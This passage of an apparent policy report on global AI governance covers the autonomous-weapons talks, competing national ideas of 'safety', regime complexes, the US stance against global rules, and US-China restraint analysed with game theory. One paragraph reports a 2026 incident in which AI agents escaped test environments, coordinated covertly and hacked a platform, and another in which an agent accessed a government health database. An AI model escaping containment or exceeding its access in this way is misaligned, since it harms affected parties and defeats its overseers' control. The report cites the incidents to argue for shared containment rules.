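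A treaty on autonomous weapons might not have applied to either case. If an officer approves each target, the system does not attack without human intervention, so it falls outside the definition that Austria, the Red Cross and the United States all use in some form. Negotiators could cover such systems by treating an officer's automatic approval as no approval. They would then need a test for whether a review is real, such as the minimum evidence an officer must examine or a limit on how many targets one officer may approve in a day.

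The American position has the advantage on coverage, because humanitarian law governs every attack in an armed conflict, however the attacker chose the target, and the Political Declaration applies to all military AI. It is weaker on accountability. An investigator assessing whether an officer exercised "appropriate" judgment would need to know what the software recommended, what the officer saw and how long the review took. The army holds those records, and the declaration cannot require it to release them.

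Weapons are also becoming more autonomous. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, armed drones that can strike targets independently have appeared in a few conflict zones, though not yet on a large scale. Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that current wars were being used to test AI-enabled targeting, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He warned against using AI as a "convenient alibi" to avoid accountability.

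### How one state can block a text in Geneva

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which 128 states have ratified. The convention is a framework to which states add protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text.

A state seldom has to use this veto openly. It can ask for square brackets around a phrase, which mark it as not agreed, and offer a weaker alternative. It can also say that its capital has sent no instructions. As the deadline approaches, the majority must choose between a weaker text and no text. The objecting state can then make the same demand about the next phrase.

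The United States argued that the forum is useful because it works by consensus, and that talks that exclude or overrule some interested states could produce conflicting sets of rules. Consensus worked in 1995, when the CCW's members agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. But few armies expected to depend on blinding lasers, whereas the leading military powers are investing heavily in autonomous weapons.

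An expert group was to draw up "elements of an instrument" for a review conference in November 2026, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Shortly before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that states begin formal negotiations. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed.

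*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal changed during the week. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News and Geo News also report that opposition from military powers had weakened the text.

| Stage of the conference | What the draft asked states to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
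| Thursday evening | The same, with all the main terms in brackets and "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

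Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" until the end of the talks. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) also named Russia among the countries slowing the talks. The final text gives states until 2028 to work out an instrument by consensus and does not settle whether it will be binding.

### What the 2026 decision changed

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. The wording gives the optimistic view some support. The experts' earlier task was to draw up elements of an instrument, but states must now produce the instrument itself by a deadline. Clear rules on testing, training and mission limits, even voluntary ones, could be useful to armies.

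Critics have the stronger argument about timing. Guterres and the Red Cross wanted a finished treaty by 2026, but by the end of that year states had not even agreed to use the word "negotiate". The United States and Russia can still block a binding text in 2028. Waiting also helps the states that are building the weapons, since each year they have more systems that a ban would require them to abandon.

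Supporters of a treaty could move negotiations from Geneva to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote and has opened treaty negotiations before. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons, but the Assembly adopted the treaty by a large majority within days. China joined it seven years later, while Russia has never signed it.

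Groups of willing states have negotiated treaties outside the UN, including the bans on anti-personnel landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008). China, Russia and the United States joined neither. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way could bind about 100 states, set a standard that others would come under pressure to meet, and discourage companies in member states from making prohibited weapons. But it would not legally bind two rival navies if neither of their governments had joined.

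## Whether states with different priorities can share one framework

States have so far joined AI agreements selectively, as the dispute over autonomous weapons shows. Some governments mainly fear frontier models, while others worry more about discrimination, surveillance or losing access to the technology. These differences rule out a shared framework only if they lead governments to reject common rules. States' choices in 2024 are the most direct evidence of whether they do.

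### Who joined what in 2024

The eight states in this table differ in wealth, political system and the size of their AI industries. For the two UN resolutions, "yes" means only that a state let the General Assembly adopt them without a vote.

| Text or body | US | China | UK | France | India | Brazil | Kenya | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two UN resolutions on AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
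| G20 declaration, Rio | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Through the African Union | Yes |
| BRICS declaration, Kazan | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Leaders' declaration, Seoul | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Ministers' statement, Seoul | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AI safety institute network | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Council of Europe convention | Signed | No | Signed | Through the EU | No | No | No | No |

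The texts accepted by all or nearly all of the eight require the least of them. The eight are divided over texts that name severe risks, set up joint testing or create legal duties.

The United States, Britain and France made the same choice as one another on whether to join each text. So did China, Brazil and Russia as a separate group, although their policies differ greatly. Brazil has pressed for binding rules on autonomous weapons, while Russia voted against a resolution that only continued discussions about them. Governments can therefore join the same texts for opposite reasons.

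India and Kenya fit neither group. India is the only one of the eight that joined both the BRICS declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement on severe risks. Kenya, which has little frontier AI of its own, joined the Seoul statement and the network of testing institutes. A developing country can evidently want both access to AI and tests of its dangers.

Many of these groups were closed or open only by invitation, so a state's absence does not always mean it refused to join. Most of the 118 states missing from the earlier initiatives faced similar barriers.

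The table also covers only one year. In 2024 the United States joined everything in it except the BRICS declaration, but by September 2025 it opposed global governance of AI altogether. An election changed the American position, even though the country's place in the AI industry was about the same.

### What national strategies have in common

According to *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025), 85% of national strategies include ethical or responsible AI as an aim, 65% include international collaboration, and 45% include national security. The ethical aim is so common that it does little to distinguish one strategy from another. National security distinguishes them more, because it gives a government a reason to keep its methods secret. A government that supports its chip or software companies for security reasons will hesitate to open them to foreign inspectors, even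 if it shares the inspectors' concerns.

Singh, Dua and Shehu, in *Diffusion of Power and Multiplexed Governance*, used software to look for shared themes in national strategies. They analysed 60 sets of documents, from 53 countries (not including Kenya), the European Union and six UN-linked bodies.

Their method, topic modelling, treats a topic as a set of words that tend to occur together, each with its own probability, and a document as a mixture of topics. Suppose that a strategy is 70% about farming and 30% about defence. If "crop" makes up 2% of the words in the farming topic and 0.1% in the defence topic, the model expects it to make up 1.43% of the strategy (0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 0.1%). The software works backwards from the words in the documents to the topics and mixtures that best explain them. Because the results depend on settings such as the number of topics, Singh and colleagues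 ran thousands of models and merged similar topics. They ended up with 18, including these seven:

| Main themes | Where the topic was prominent |
|---|---|
| Government programmes, labour markets, public trust | The EU and 30 countries, mostly European but including India, Singapore and Uganda |
| Inclusion, productivity, start-ups | Seven Latin American countries, Spain and Turkey |
| Investment, farming, emerging markets | The World Bank, Egypt, India, Mauritius, Qatar, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates |
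| Digital upgrades, tourism, certification | Russia, Serbia, Ukraine and seven other countries |
| Scientific theory, hardware, unmanned equipment | China |
| Benchmarks, test facilities, bias testing | United States |
| Research centres, deep learning, university posts | Canada |

In *AI's Shadow Global Governance* (Project Syndicate, 2026), Singh describes the Chinese and US strategies as mainly concerned with global dominance, research and scientific expertise. Each stood apart from all the others. The other countries' strategies often shared topics across regions, which Singh takes as evidence that these countries learn from each other without waiting for either power. UN-linked bodies other than the World Bank had little in common with national plans, so they may have limited influence on them.

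The finding that the two powers stood alone is less certain than it looks. Canada also had a topic to itself, and few people would call it isolated. In an earlier analysis of 54 national plans, *2023 Global Artificial Intelligence Infrastructures Report*, Singh, Shehu and colleagues (2023) found that the United States, China and Japan shared a topic about science and technology. According to *Unpacking the ‘AI wardrobe’*, the three separated once the team added documents from ministries and agencies.

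Spain and Latin America may also cluster together partly because their officials write in the same language. One of the most distinctive words in the Latin American topic of 2023 was "axis", a machine translation of the Spanish *ejes*, which the plans used for broad objectives.

Antoine and Chalmers, in *How countries write their AI futures*, tried to avoid this problem by scoring 56 strategies on eight themes, such as ethics, growth and public services, rather than on their vocabulary. They placed the United States in a group with Bangladesh, Brazil and Britain, and China in a group with India and Japan. They warned that a country's group depends on which document is scored. They used the American action plan of 2025, and a narrower text from March 2026 would have put the United States in a different group.

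Countries do not divide neatly into American, European and Chinese camps under either method. Patterns in scientific research are just as mixed. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) describes Britain as moving closer to the United States and away from China, India as doing the reverse, and France as moving closer to both. But countries with similar strategies may still vote differently. India and Japan may share China's emphasis on economic growth and public services and still distrust its proposals.

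### How "safety" hid different aims

Diplomats often reach agreement by choosing a word that each government can interpret in its own way. "Safety" served this purpose in 2024.

In Washington, "safety" mainly meant testing advanced models for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons. The Biden administration relied largely on voluntary promises from companies, which also covered bias and privacy. In Brussels, safety was closer to consumer protection and human rights. The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for riskier uses and bans some, including emotion recognition at work.

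The Chinese government counted political stability as part of AI safety. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Ding, 2025) notes that the Communist Party's Central Committee resolved in 2024 to set up oversight systems for AI safety. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes Chinese rules from 2023 that restrict chatbots from producing false or harmful information, including content about the "subversion of state power". The government's idea of safety went beyond censorship, since it also worried about losing control of AI.

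Kenya accepted two accounts of AI safety. It joined the Seoul ministers' statement, which recognised the dangers of frontier models, and it belongs to the African Union, whose strategy covers wider harms such as fake election content. Everyday systems may matter as much to an official in Nairobi as frontier models do. M-Pesa, a mobile payment service that began in Kenya, now uses machine learning, and a fault in such a system could leave people unable to buy food.

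The United States, the European Union, China and Kenya could all sign a statement in favour of "safe AI" without agreeing on whether a particular chatbot is safe. Suppose a company wants to offer the same chatbot in all four places. The chatbot refuses to help make a nerve agent, but it accurately describes a protest that Chinese censors have banned from discussion, ranks female job applicants slightly too low, and mistranslates medical terms into Swahili. An American laboratory that tests only for severe dangers would pass it. European regulators would object to the hiring advice, Chinese regulators to the account of the protest, and a Kenyan hospital to the translations.

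The word "fairness" causes the same difficulty. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, point out that every G20 member supports fairness in AI, but that the EU moved to ban facial recognition while China permitted systems that recognise ethnicity in the name of social stability. The final EU law still lets police use biometric identification for a short list of crimes. Even so, the EU and China differ enough that a company could not tell from a shared commitment to fairness what it could sell.

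States also use "sovereignty" for different purposes. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* argues that China uses the term to defend state control. The African Union wants sovereign AI to reduce dependence on foreign companies, while American officials use the word to encourage countries to buy American systems and run them within their own borders.

Agreement is easier when negotiators name a specific failure. All four governments in the example would want the chatbot to refuse the request for a nerve agent, and their experts could agree on how to test this without settling what it should say about protests. *How National Narratives Drive AI Policy* (2026) recommends this approach and looks for narrow technical areas where countries with clashing views of AI need the same thing.

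There is some evidence that states with different priorities can agree in some areas. The Bennett School's *Global opportunities for AI policy in 2025* (2024) reviewed hundreds of policy documents and identified early agreement on AI in agriculture, cybersecurity, the environment, education and health. It concentrated on organisations with Western roots, which makes agreement look easier than it is. A follow-up, the School's *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025), examined regional forums that represent 62% of the world economy. It found that they pursued shared safety aims flexibly, to suit local needs. States can join a flexible framework more easily, but it is then harder to tell whether they are all doing the same thing.

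### The case against a strong central body

Roberts and colleagues argue that a single powerful AI institution is unrealistic for three connected reasons, one of which is rivalry between states. AI has civilian and military uses, so a technical advance can make a country both richer and more dangerous. No world government exists to enforce promises between states, and each state suspects that others will gain by breaking them. States' efforts to protect themselves then deepen the mistrust. At the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, a Chinese delegate said that American export controls were undermining the prospects for cooperation.

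International institutions normally ease such problems by giving states a place to negotiate and share information. But Roberts and colleagues think many of these institutions no longer work well. They have far more members than at their founding, they deal with more complicated problems, and they have been slow to adapt. New organisations have filled some gaps but created overlapping mandates.

The third obstacle is disagreement about what to fix. China, the EU and the United States have most of the capacity to build and regulate AI, so a deal among the three might be enough to reduce the main risks. In 2024, however, the EU preferred new regulation, the United States preferred a lighter approach, and China preferred a mix of industry self-discipline and targeted rules. Experts also disagreed, with some fearing future catastrophes and others caring more about existing harms such as bias.

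A central agency would need powers that no comparable body has had, including access to companies' private work, and those companies would have a strong incentive to influence it. Roberts and colleagues therefore recommend strengthening existing institutions. They could agree on targets, share information, form partnerships and settle conflicts over who does what. A respected expert body would give them a common set of facts.

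Roberts and colleagues preferred a UN body for this work but doubted that states could create one, so they suggested the OECD as a stopgap. The G20 could ask the OECD to take on specific projects, as it had done for international tax, which would give countries outside the OECD more reason to trust the results. States have since created a UN scientific panel, which shows that they were less divided over evidence than Roberts and colleagues feared. But no international body has gained enforcement powers, so the doubts about a strong agency have so far proved correct.

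Roberts and colleagues use climate policy as their main precedent. After the Copenhagen conference of 2009 failed to produce a strong agreement, cities, companies and national governments took more action of their own. Roberts and colleagues concede that AI involves sharper competition and deeper conflicts over values. The timing also differs. When a country breaks a climate promise, the harm builds gradually and others have years to respond, whereas a developer that loses control of a frontier model may cause serious harm before any forum meets.

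### A regime complex

Political scientists call a set of overlapping institutions with no single authority above them a regime complex. The Carnegie Endowment expected AI governance to take this form. It divided the work into four functions, each of which already had at least one institution or proposal by the end of 2024:

- **Scientific understanding:** Bengio's report and the planned UN panel
- **Rules and standards:** the OECD principles, the Hiroshima code and the Council of Europe's convention
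- **Access to AI:** the UN's work on capacity-building
- **Security:** the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and the conferences on military AI

This arrangement lets work on one function continue while another stalls, so the failure of weapons talks in Geneva need not delay training for officials in Africa. Membership can also vary by function, so that every state can help decide how to share the benefits of AI while a few with the right expertise exchange sensitive test results. Governments can begin with voluntary norms where a treaty would take too long.

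Carnegie also acknowledged that, without anyone in charge, institutions may duplicate work, leave gaps and make it unclear who is responsible for a failure. Dissatisfied states can also set up rival bodies, as China has arguably done with its World AI Cooperation Organization. Carnegie cited cyberspace as a warning, because disputes between the major powers left its governance badly fragmented.

### Weak rules and overloaded delegations

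A possible objection to this arrangement is forum shopping, in which states or companies choose the institution that suits them best. The International Organization for Standardization, the International Electrotechnical Commission, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers and the UN's telecommunications agency all work on technical standards for AI. A company that says its camera detects emotions can follow the least demanding of the available standards and still advertise that the camera meets an international standard. Similarly, a government can promote the forum whose rules don't restrict its own practices.

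Having many forums also favours rich countries. A government that wanted a say in the main AI discussions between April and November 2024 needed people in Vienna, Seoul (twice), New York and San Francisco, as well as at the weapons talks in Geneva. African governments also had the African Union's meeting in Accra. The United States can send different specialists to each, but a small foreign ministry may have one official who covers AI along with telecommunications and trade. Missing a technical meeting can mean losing the chance to change a text. Roberts and colleagues make a similar point about civil society groups.

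Countries may not feel they have more choice when there are more models to choose from. Schoemaker (2026), in *The Politics of Inevitability*, argues that competition between American-led, Chinese-led and UN-led models pushes countries with limited capacity to align with a powerful bloc instead of shaping their own approach.

But a single forum would not necessarily produce stronger rules. Chatham House warns that consensus at the UN tends to reduce texts to what the least willing state will accept. A state can weaken the rules of a single forum by threatening to block them, although having several forums lets it avoid rules it dislikes by choosing a different one.

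Whether separate forums are enough depends on the problem. If a few developers cause most of the risk, separate forums let willing governments act without waiting for the rest. In a weakest-link problem, such as access to a model that can help make a biological weapon, one country staying out may defeat the purpose. Such problems need a common minimum standard, even if different institutions carry it out.

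Better coordination could also reduce the burden on small delegations. Guterres told the Security Council in September 2025 that the new UN bodies would give every country a seat and reduce fragmentation (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* explains that one aim of the dialogue is to help national governance systems work together. Joint calendars, remote participation and acceptance of one another's test results would help more than another declaration.

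### The American case for national control

The Trump administration has disputed that states need a common framework. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN that the United States would "totally reject" centralised control and global governance of AI (Axios, 2025). Kratsios (2026) made the case in more detail in New Delhi, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*.

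Kratsios argued that governance "must be local" because people in different countries have different needs. In his view, adding rules for particular uses of AI to existing law would give companies more certainty than a new system of control. A general focus on speculative risks, he argued, would protect established companies, which can afford to comply, and shut developing countries out of the market. He compared AI to nuclear power, where he believed fear had delayed the benefits for decades. He also warned that central control in the name of safety could make tyranny more likely.

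The disagreement over the word "safety" strengthens this argument. If the Chinese government treats criticism of itself as unsafe and the US government does not, a global authority over AI safety would have to take a side or avoid the subject. A powerful bloc might eventually turn such an authority into a censor. Democratic governments are at least accountable to their own voters. National governments can also try different approaches, which is useful because the UN's scientific panel has found little evidence about which rules work.

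The United States also offered an alternative. Kratsios announced loans for poorer countries that buy American AI, support for local companies, and volunteers to help with installation. In June 2026 the State Department official Jacob Helberg introduced a Declaration on AI Opportunity and urged countries to seek "innovation sovereignty", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He meant the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs without trying to build every part of the technology at home.

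The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, replied that the United States was objecting to something the UN had not proposed. NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* quotes Gill as saying that regulation stays in "sovereign jurisdictions", while the UN provides places to cooperate. This accurately describes the institutions that states created in 2025, but it is a weaker answer to proposals that go further, such as Guterres's later call for independent oversight of advanced models.

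Local control also cannot stop harm that begins abroad. In July 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) describes this incident and another in Australia, where an OpenAI agent accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia can prosecute offences and restrict what OpenAI sells there, but it cannot supervise tests in an American laboratory. It needs either American cooperation or an agreement on how developers must contain their systems.

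The Trump administration accepts part of this reasoning within the United States. It wants a single national framework for AI and has tried to stop states from writing their own rules, partly because companies dislike dealing with many different systems. Companies would have the same complaint about separate rules in nearly 200 countries. The comparison is imperfect because the world has no common elected government like the one American states share, but it undermines the claim that local rules always give companies more certainty.

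The offer of American technology addresses only some concerns about access. Kratsios promised that buyers would own their infrastructure and keep their data within their borders. They would still depend on American suppliers for new chips and updates, and a government cannot tell whether a model is safe just by owning the data centre that runs it.

American officials have not ruled out limited cooperation. Helberg saw "potential benefits" in coordinating with partners on some security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Kratsios also announced an industry-led initiative on shared standards for AI agents. The administration therefore objects less to common rules than to international bodies that might set them.

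The White House has become more isolated as concern about AI has grown. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked governments at the UN Security Council to establish safeguards (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for common testing standards and an agreement not to let AI build biological weapons. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that governments could not ignore the companies' warnings. Kratsios replied that worries about control did not justify a pause or a new global structure. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with Xi Jinping's position.

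The United States may be right even though it is isolated, and a framework adopted without it would not cover many of the leading developers. But its objection is most persuasive against a body that would decide what AI may say or how each country should use it, and much less so against common rules for containing dangerous systems and warning other countries about accidents.

### Signs that a shared framework works

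The number of governments that change their laws, purchasing or testing because of an agreement is a better measure of its success than the number that sign it, because weak texts attract more signatures. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. According to Roberts and colleagues, fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO on the tools for putting it into practice by March 2023.

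If states accepted each other's test results, that would be stronger evidence that they can share a framework. Regulators in Brussels, Beijing and Nairobi could keep separate rules on speech and hiring but accept the same test of whether a model helps with chemical weapons. If a Kenyan laboratory found a serious weakness and an American or Chinese developer had to fix it before selling the model in any of the three markets, all three would be keeping their own priorities within a shared framework.

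Accidents will also test whether states can share a framework. Chatham House expects that durable AI governance may emerge only after a crisis. The incidents of 2026 did attract attention, with AI coming up in 128 of the 194 speeches at that year's General Assembly debate, up from five in 2022. If a shared framework worked, a government affected by an escaped AI agent would learn of it within hours or days, from the developer or the developer's home government, with enough technical detail to protect its own systems.

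A framework must also survive a change of government in a powerful member. The American reversal of 2025 showed how quickly political support can disappear. Testing agreements, incident contacts and shared funding would be more durable if officials and companies in several countries relied on them every week, since abandoning them would then cause immediate disruption. Poorer members would have similar reason to value the framework if money and computing power arrived on time and changes their delegates proposed were made to the text.

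## Whether the United States and China can accept shared limits

Because the United States and China hold most of the world's AI computing power, limits on frontier models would achieve little unless both countries accepted them. Each would have to give up a possible advantage and rely on the other to do the same. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps show when accepting such limits would make sense.

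### Two versions of the race

Suppose each state decides once, without knowing the other's decision, whether to restrain its most advanced AI work or to race. The table shows one state's score for each outcome, and higher scores are better for that state.

| The state's choice | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 1 |
| Race, if winning alone pays | 4 | 2 |
| Race, if the danger is shared | 2.5 | 2 |

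In a prisoner's dilemma where winning alone is worth 4 points, a state that expects the other to hold back gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If it expects the other to race, it gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better by one point in both cases, so both states race and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both held back.

Now suppose that a state that races alone could lose control of its own systems, and that this danger cuts its payoff to 2.5. The better choice now depends on *p*, the probability that the other state will restrain:

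- Restraining is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*.
- Racing is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 0.5*p*.

Restraint is better when 1 + 2*p* is greater than 2 + 0.5*p*, or when *p* is above two thirds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each state is willing to restrain itself, but only if it is fairly confident that the other will too. At even odds, restraint is worth 2 and racing 2.25, so two states that are unsure of each other will still race. If inspections exposed cheating early enough to raise the payoff for restraining alone from 1 to 1.5, the necessary confidence would fall from two thirds to one half.

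The two games differ only in the payoff from racing alone. A state will put this payoff above 3 if it believes that it can control what it builds, that the lead will bring a large advantage, and that any accident will mostly hurt others. If it doubts these things enough, it will put the payoff below 3.

Restraint works only if both states see the danger. If the United States thinks winning alone is worth 4, it will race no matter what China does. China may think winning alone is worth only 2.5, but if it knows what the United States believes, it will expect the United States to race and will race too.

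Even in a prisoner's dilemma, states can show restraint if they face the same choice repeatedly and can see what the other did last time. Suppose that each threatens to race forever after a breach. Cheating then gains a state one point now (4 instead of 3) and loses it one point in every later round (2 instead of 3). If the state values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, the later losses add up to *d*/(1 − *d*). They match or exceed the gain when *d* is at least one half, so a state that cares enough about the future will keep the agreement. But the threat fails if one breach could bring a permanent lead, because the other state would have no way to punish the breach.

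### Who holds each view

Chatham House describes the competition as similar to a prisoner's dilemma. The winner would gain artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and with it a strategic advantage its rivals could not match, while losing could threaten a state's existence. American officials in both parties have reasoned this way. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in 2022 that the United States needed as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. Four years later, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

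The scientists who met in Beijing and Venice saw something closer to a stag hunt, because a system that escaped human control would endanger its own country too. Miotti's argument that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity implies the same payoffs. Xi Jinping has also called for AI to remain under human control. His statement is consistent with a stag hunt, but the leader of a country that is behind in AI could also say this to get the country ahead to slow down.

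Many officials probably hold a mix of the two views. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has talked about risks that both countries share and about American labs' need to stay ahead. These positions are compatible if the shared risks are accidents and misunderstandings, which benefit neither side, and the competition is over the technology itself.

### The Geneva talks of May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to hold official talks on the risks of advanced AI. The two governments held their first meeting devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

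*From Competition to Cooperation* (Mishra, 2024) reports that the Chinese delegation objected to American "restrictions and repression" in AI, and the American delegation raised China's misuse of the technology. According to ICAS, a Washington institute that studies US-China relations, the American concern included military misuse. The United States wanted AI to be safe, secure and trustworthy, while China talked of "AI for good" and wanted the UN to have a larger role.

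The meeting produced no joint declaration or plan of action. American officials had told reporters beforehand that their technology policies were not up for negotiation, which ruled out any concession on China's main complaint. China had little reason to accept a text about its own misuse of AI. Each government issued its own account of the meeting. China said it was open to working with the United States on a global framework and standards, while the United States described communication about AI risks as part of managing competition responsibly.

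Talks can still be useful without producing an agreement. ICAS quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who took part in unofficial talks with Chinese experts, as saying it "took us a while to understand" that the Chinese side defined lethal autonomous weapons differently. Two governments with different definitions could sign a ban and later, in good faith, accuse each other of breaking it. Mishra counts eight unofficial or semi-official dialogues on AI between China and Western countries from 2022 to early 2024. Officials did not hold a second round of the Geneva talks before Biden left office.

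### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met again in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before the end of Biden's term. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and agreed on the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The nuclear commitment was the most specific one the two countries made on AI that year, and it was new for China. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar but broader promise in 2022, which covered the actions that inform and carry out a nuclear decision as well as the decision itself.

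The difference could matter in a crisis. Suppose that an AI system reports incoming missiles, estimates that the attack is real with 97% confidence, recommends a response and gives the president six minutes to choose. The president makes the decision, so the system complies with the Lima wording. But the president has no time to check the warning and may simply follow the recommendation. The statement also leaves open:

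- the use of AI to find an enemy's submarines or mobile missiles, which could make the enemy fear a disarming first strike
- cyberattacks by AI systems on nuclear command networks
- all conventional weapons, including those that could start a war that later becomes nuclear
- what counts as human control, and how either side would know that the other had kept its word

The statement was political and created no legal duty for Biden's successor. It was easy to make because neither leader had much to gain from letting a machine launch nuclear weapons. A state that automated its launch decision would gain a little speed but risk destroying itself by mistake. In the payoff table, racing alone would therefore be worth less than mutual restraint, and perhaps less than holding back while the other side raced.

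### Export controls on chips in 2024

The Biden administration was meanwhile trying to slow China's AI development. From October 2022, companies needed a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and officials normally refused it. The rules also covered some foreign products made with American technology, so that a factory in Taiwan could not supply the chips instead. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the aim was to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power for frontier models, for both military and civilian use.

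On 2 December 2024, sixteen days after the Lima meeting, the administration extended the controls to 24 more types of chip-making equipment and added 140 organisations to a trade blacklist. It also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies an AI processor with data. Without enough of it, a fast processor is idle much of the time, so the restriction also made Chinese-designed chips less useful. China responded the next day by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons.

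China argued that the United States could not ask for cooperation on AI while trying to hold back China's AI. Two years later, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in the state-owned China Daily, made the same argument and accused Washington of contradicting its words with its actions. The argument is about trust as well as fairness. If China sees each new restriction as proof that the United States is racing, it will lower its estimate of *p*, and restraint will look like a mistake even in a stag hunt.

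The American reply is that the chip controls make the world safer while the two sides talk. One argument is that a military or a group of hackers with fewer chips can do less harm. Another is that a larger lead gives American developers more time for safety work. If they are a year ahead, they can spend three months testing a model or fixing a safety problem and still be nine months ahead, but the same delay would put them behind if they were only a month ahead.

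The payoff table partly supports this reply. Restraint would be easier for China if it were short of chips, because it would gain less from racing alone, and easier for the United States if it had a comfortable lead, because it would lose less by restraining alone. But the controls do not reduce what the United States could gain by racing, and may increase it. They also work as a safety measure only if developers use the extra time for safety. In September 2026, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the lead, which suggests that his administration saw the lead as the goal.

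The misuse argument is more persuasive because it does not depend on how American companies use their time. However, it supports denying chips to particular users, while the American controls cover a whole country's companies, including those that make medical software.

### What Cold War arms control shows

The United States and the Soviet Union were at least as hostile as the United States and China are now, and they still reached agreements. In 1963, within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, they set up a hotline between their capitals and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In 1972, while American forces were fighting Soviet-backed North Vietnam, the two countries limited missile launchers and missile defences and agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies.

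These agreements did not require friendship or shared values. The two sides expected to face each other for decades, as in the repeated version of the game, and each could respond if the other cheated. They also began with measures that required little sacrifice, such as a hotline, which lets a leader explain that an incident was an accident without requiring either side to give up weapons.

Mishra finds the nuclear history grounds for optimism about AI, but recalls that early disarmament proposals were often propaganda. Each side made extreme offers that it expected the other to refuse, so that it alone would appear to want peace. Similar caution is warranted when a government calls for global AI rules that it knows its rival will reject.

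The comparison is also limited because the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles by 1972, so a freeze did not keep either side behind. A freeze on AI computing power would leave China with about a fifth of the American total, by the UN panel's estimate, and China would be unlikely to accept that. Washington would be just as unlikely to accept a rule that let China catch up first.

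Cold War arms control covered missiles, which governments owned and which had no commercial use. Private companies build most frontier AI, and the same model can help plan a military operation or run a bank. Some investors and customers, as well as some generals, would therefore oppose limits on AI. Software is also much harder to count than missile silos, which satellites could see.

Even the successes were partial. The 1972 agreement limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, so both sides added warheads. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons that year and then secretly expanded its programme. The ban had no inspections, and the Soviet leadership evidently thought it would benefit from cheating.

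Perhaps the biggest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is the time available to negotiate. The first test ban came 18 years after the bombing of Hiroshima. A frontier AI model is out of date within a year or so, so negotiators who took that long would be regulating a technology that no longer existed. The Cold War record is good evidence that rivals can quickly agree on ways to prevent accidents, but weaker evidence that they can limit a capability while one of them is ahead.

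### Leaders' meetings from 2025 to 2026

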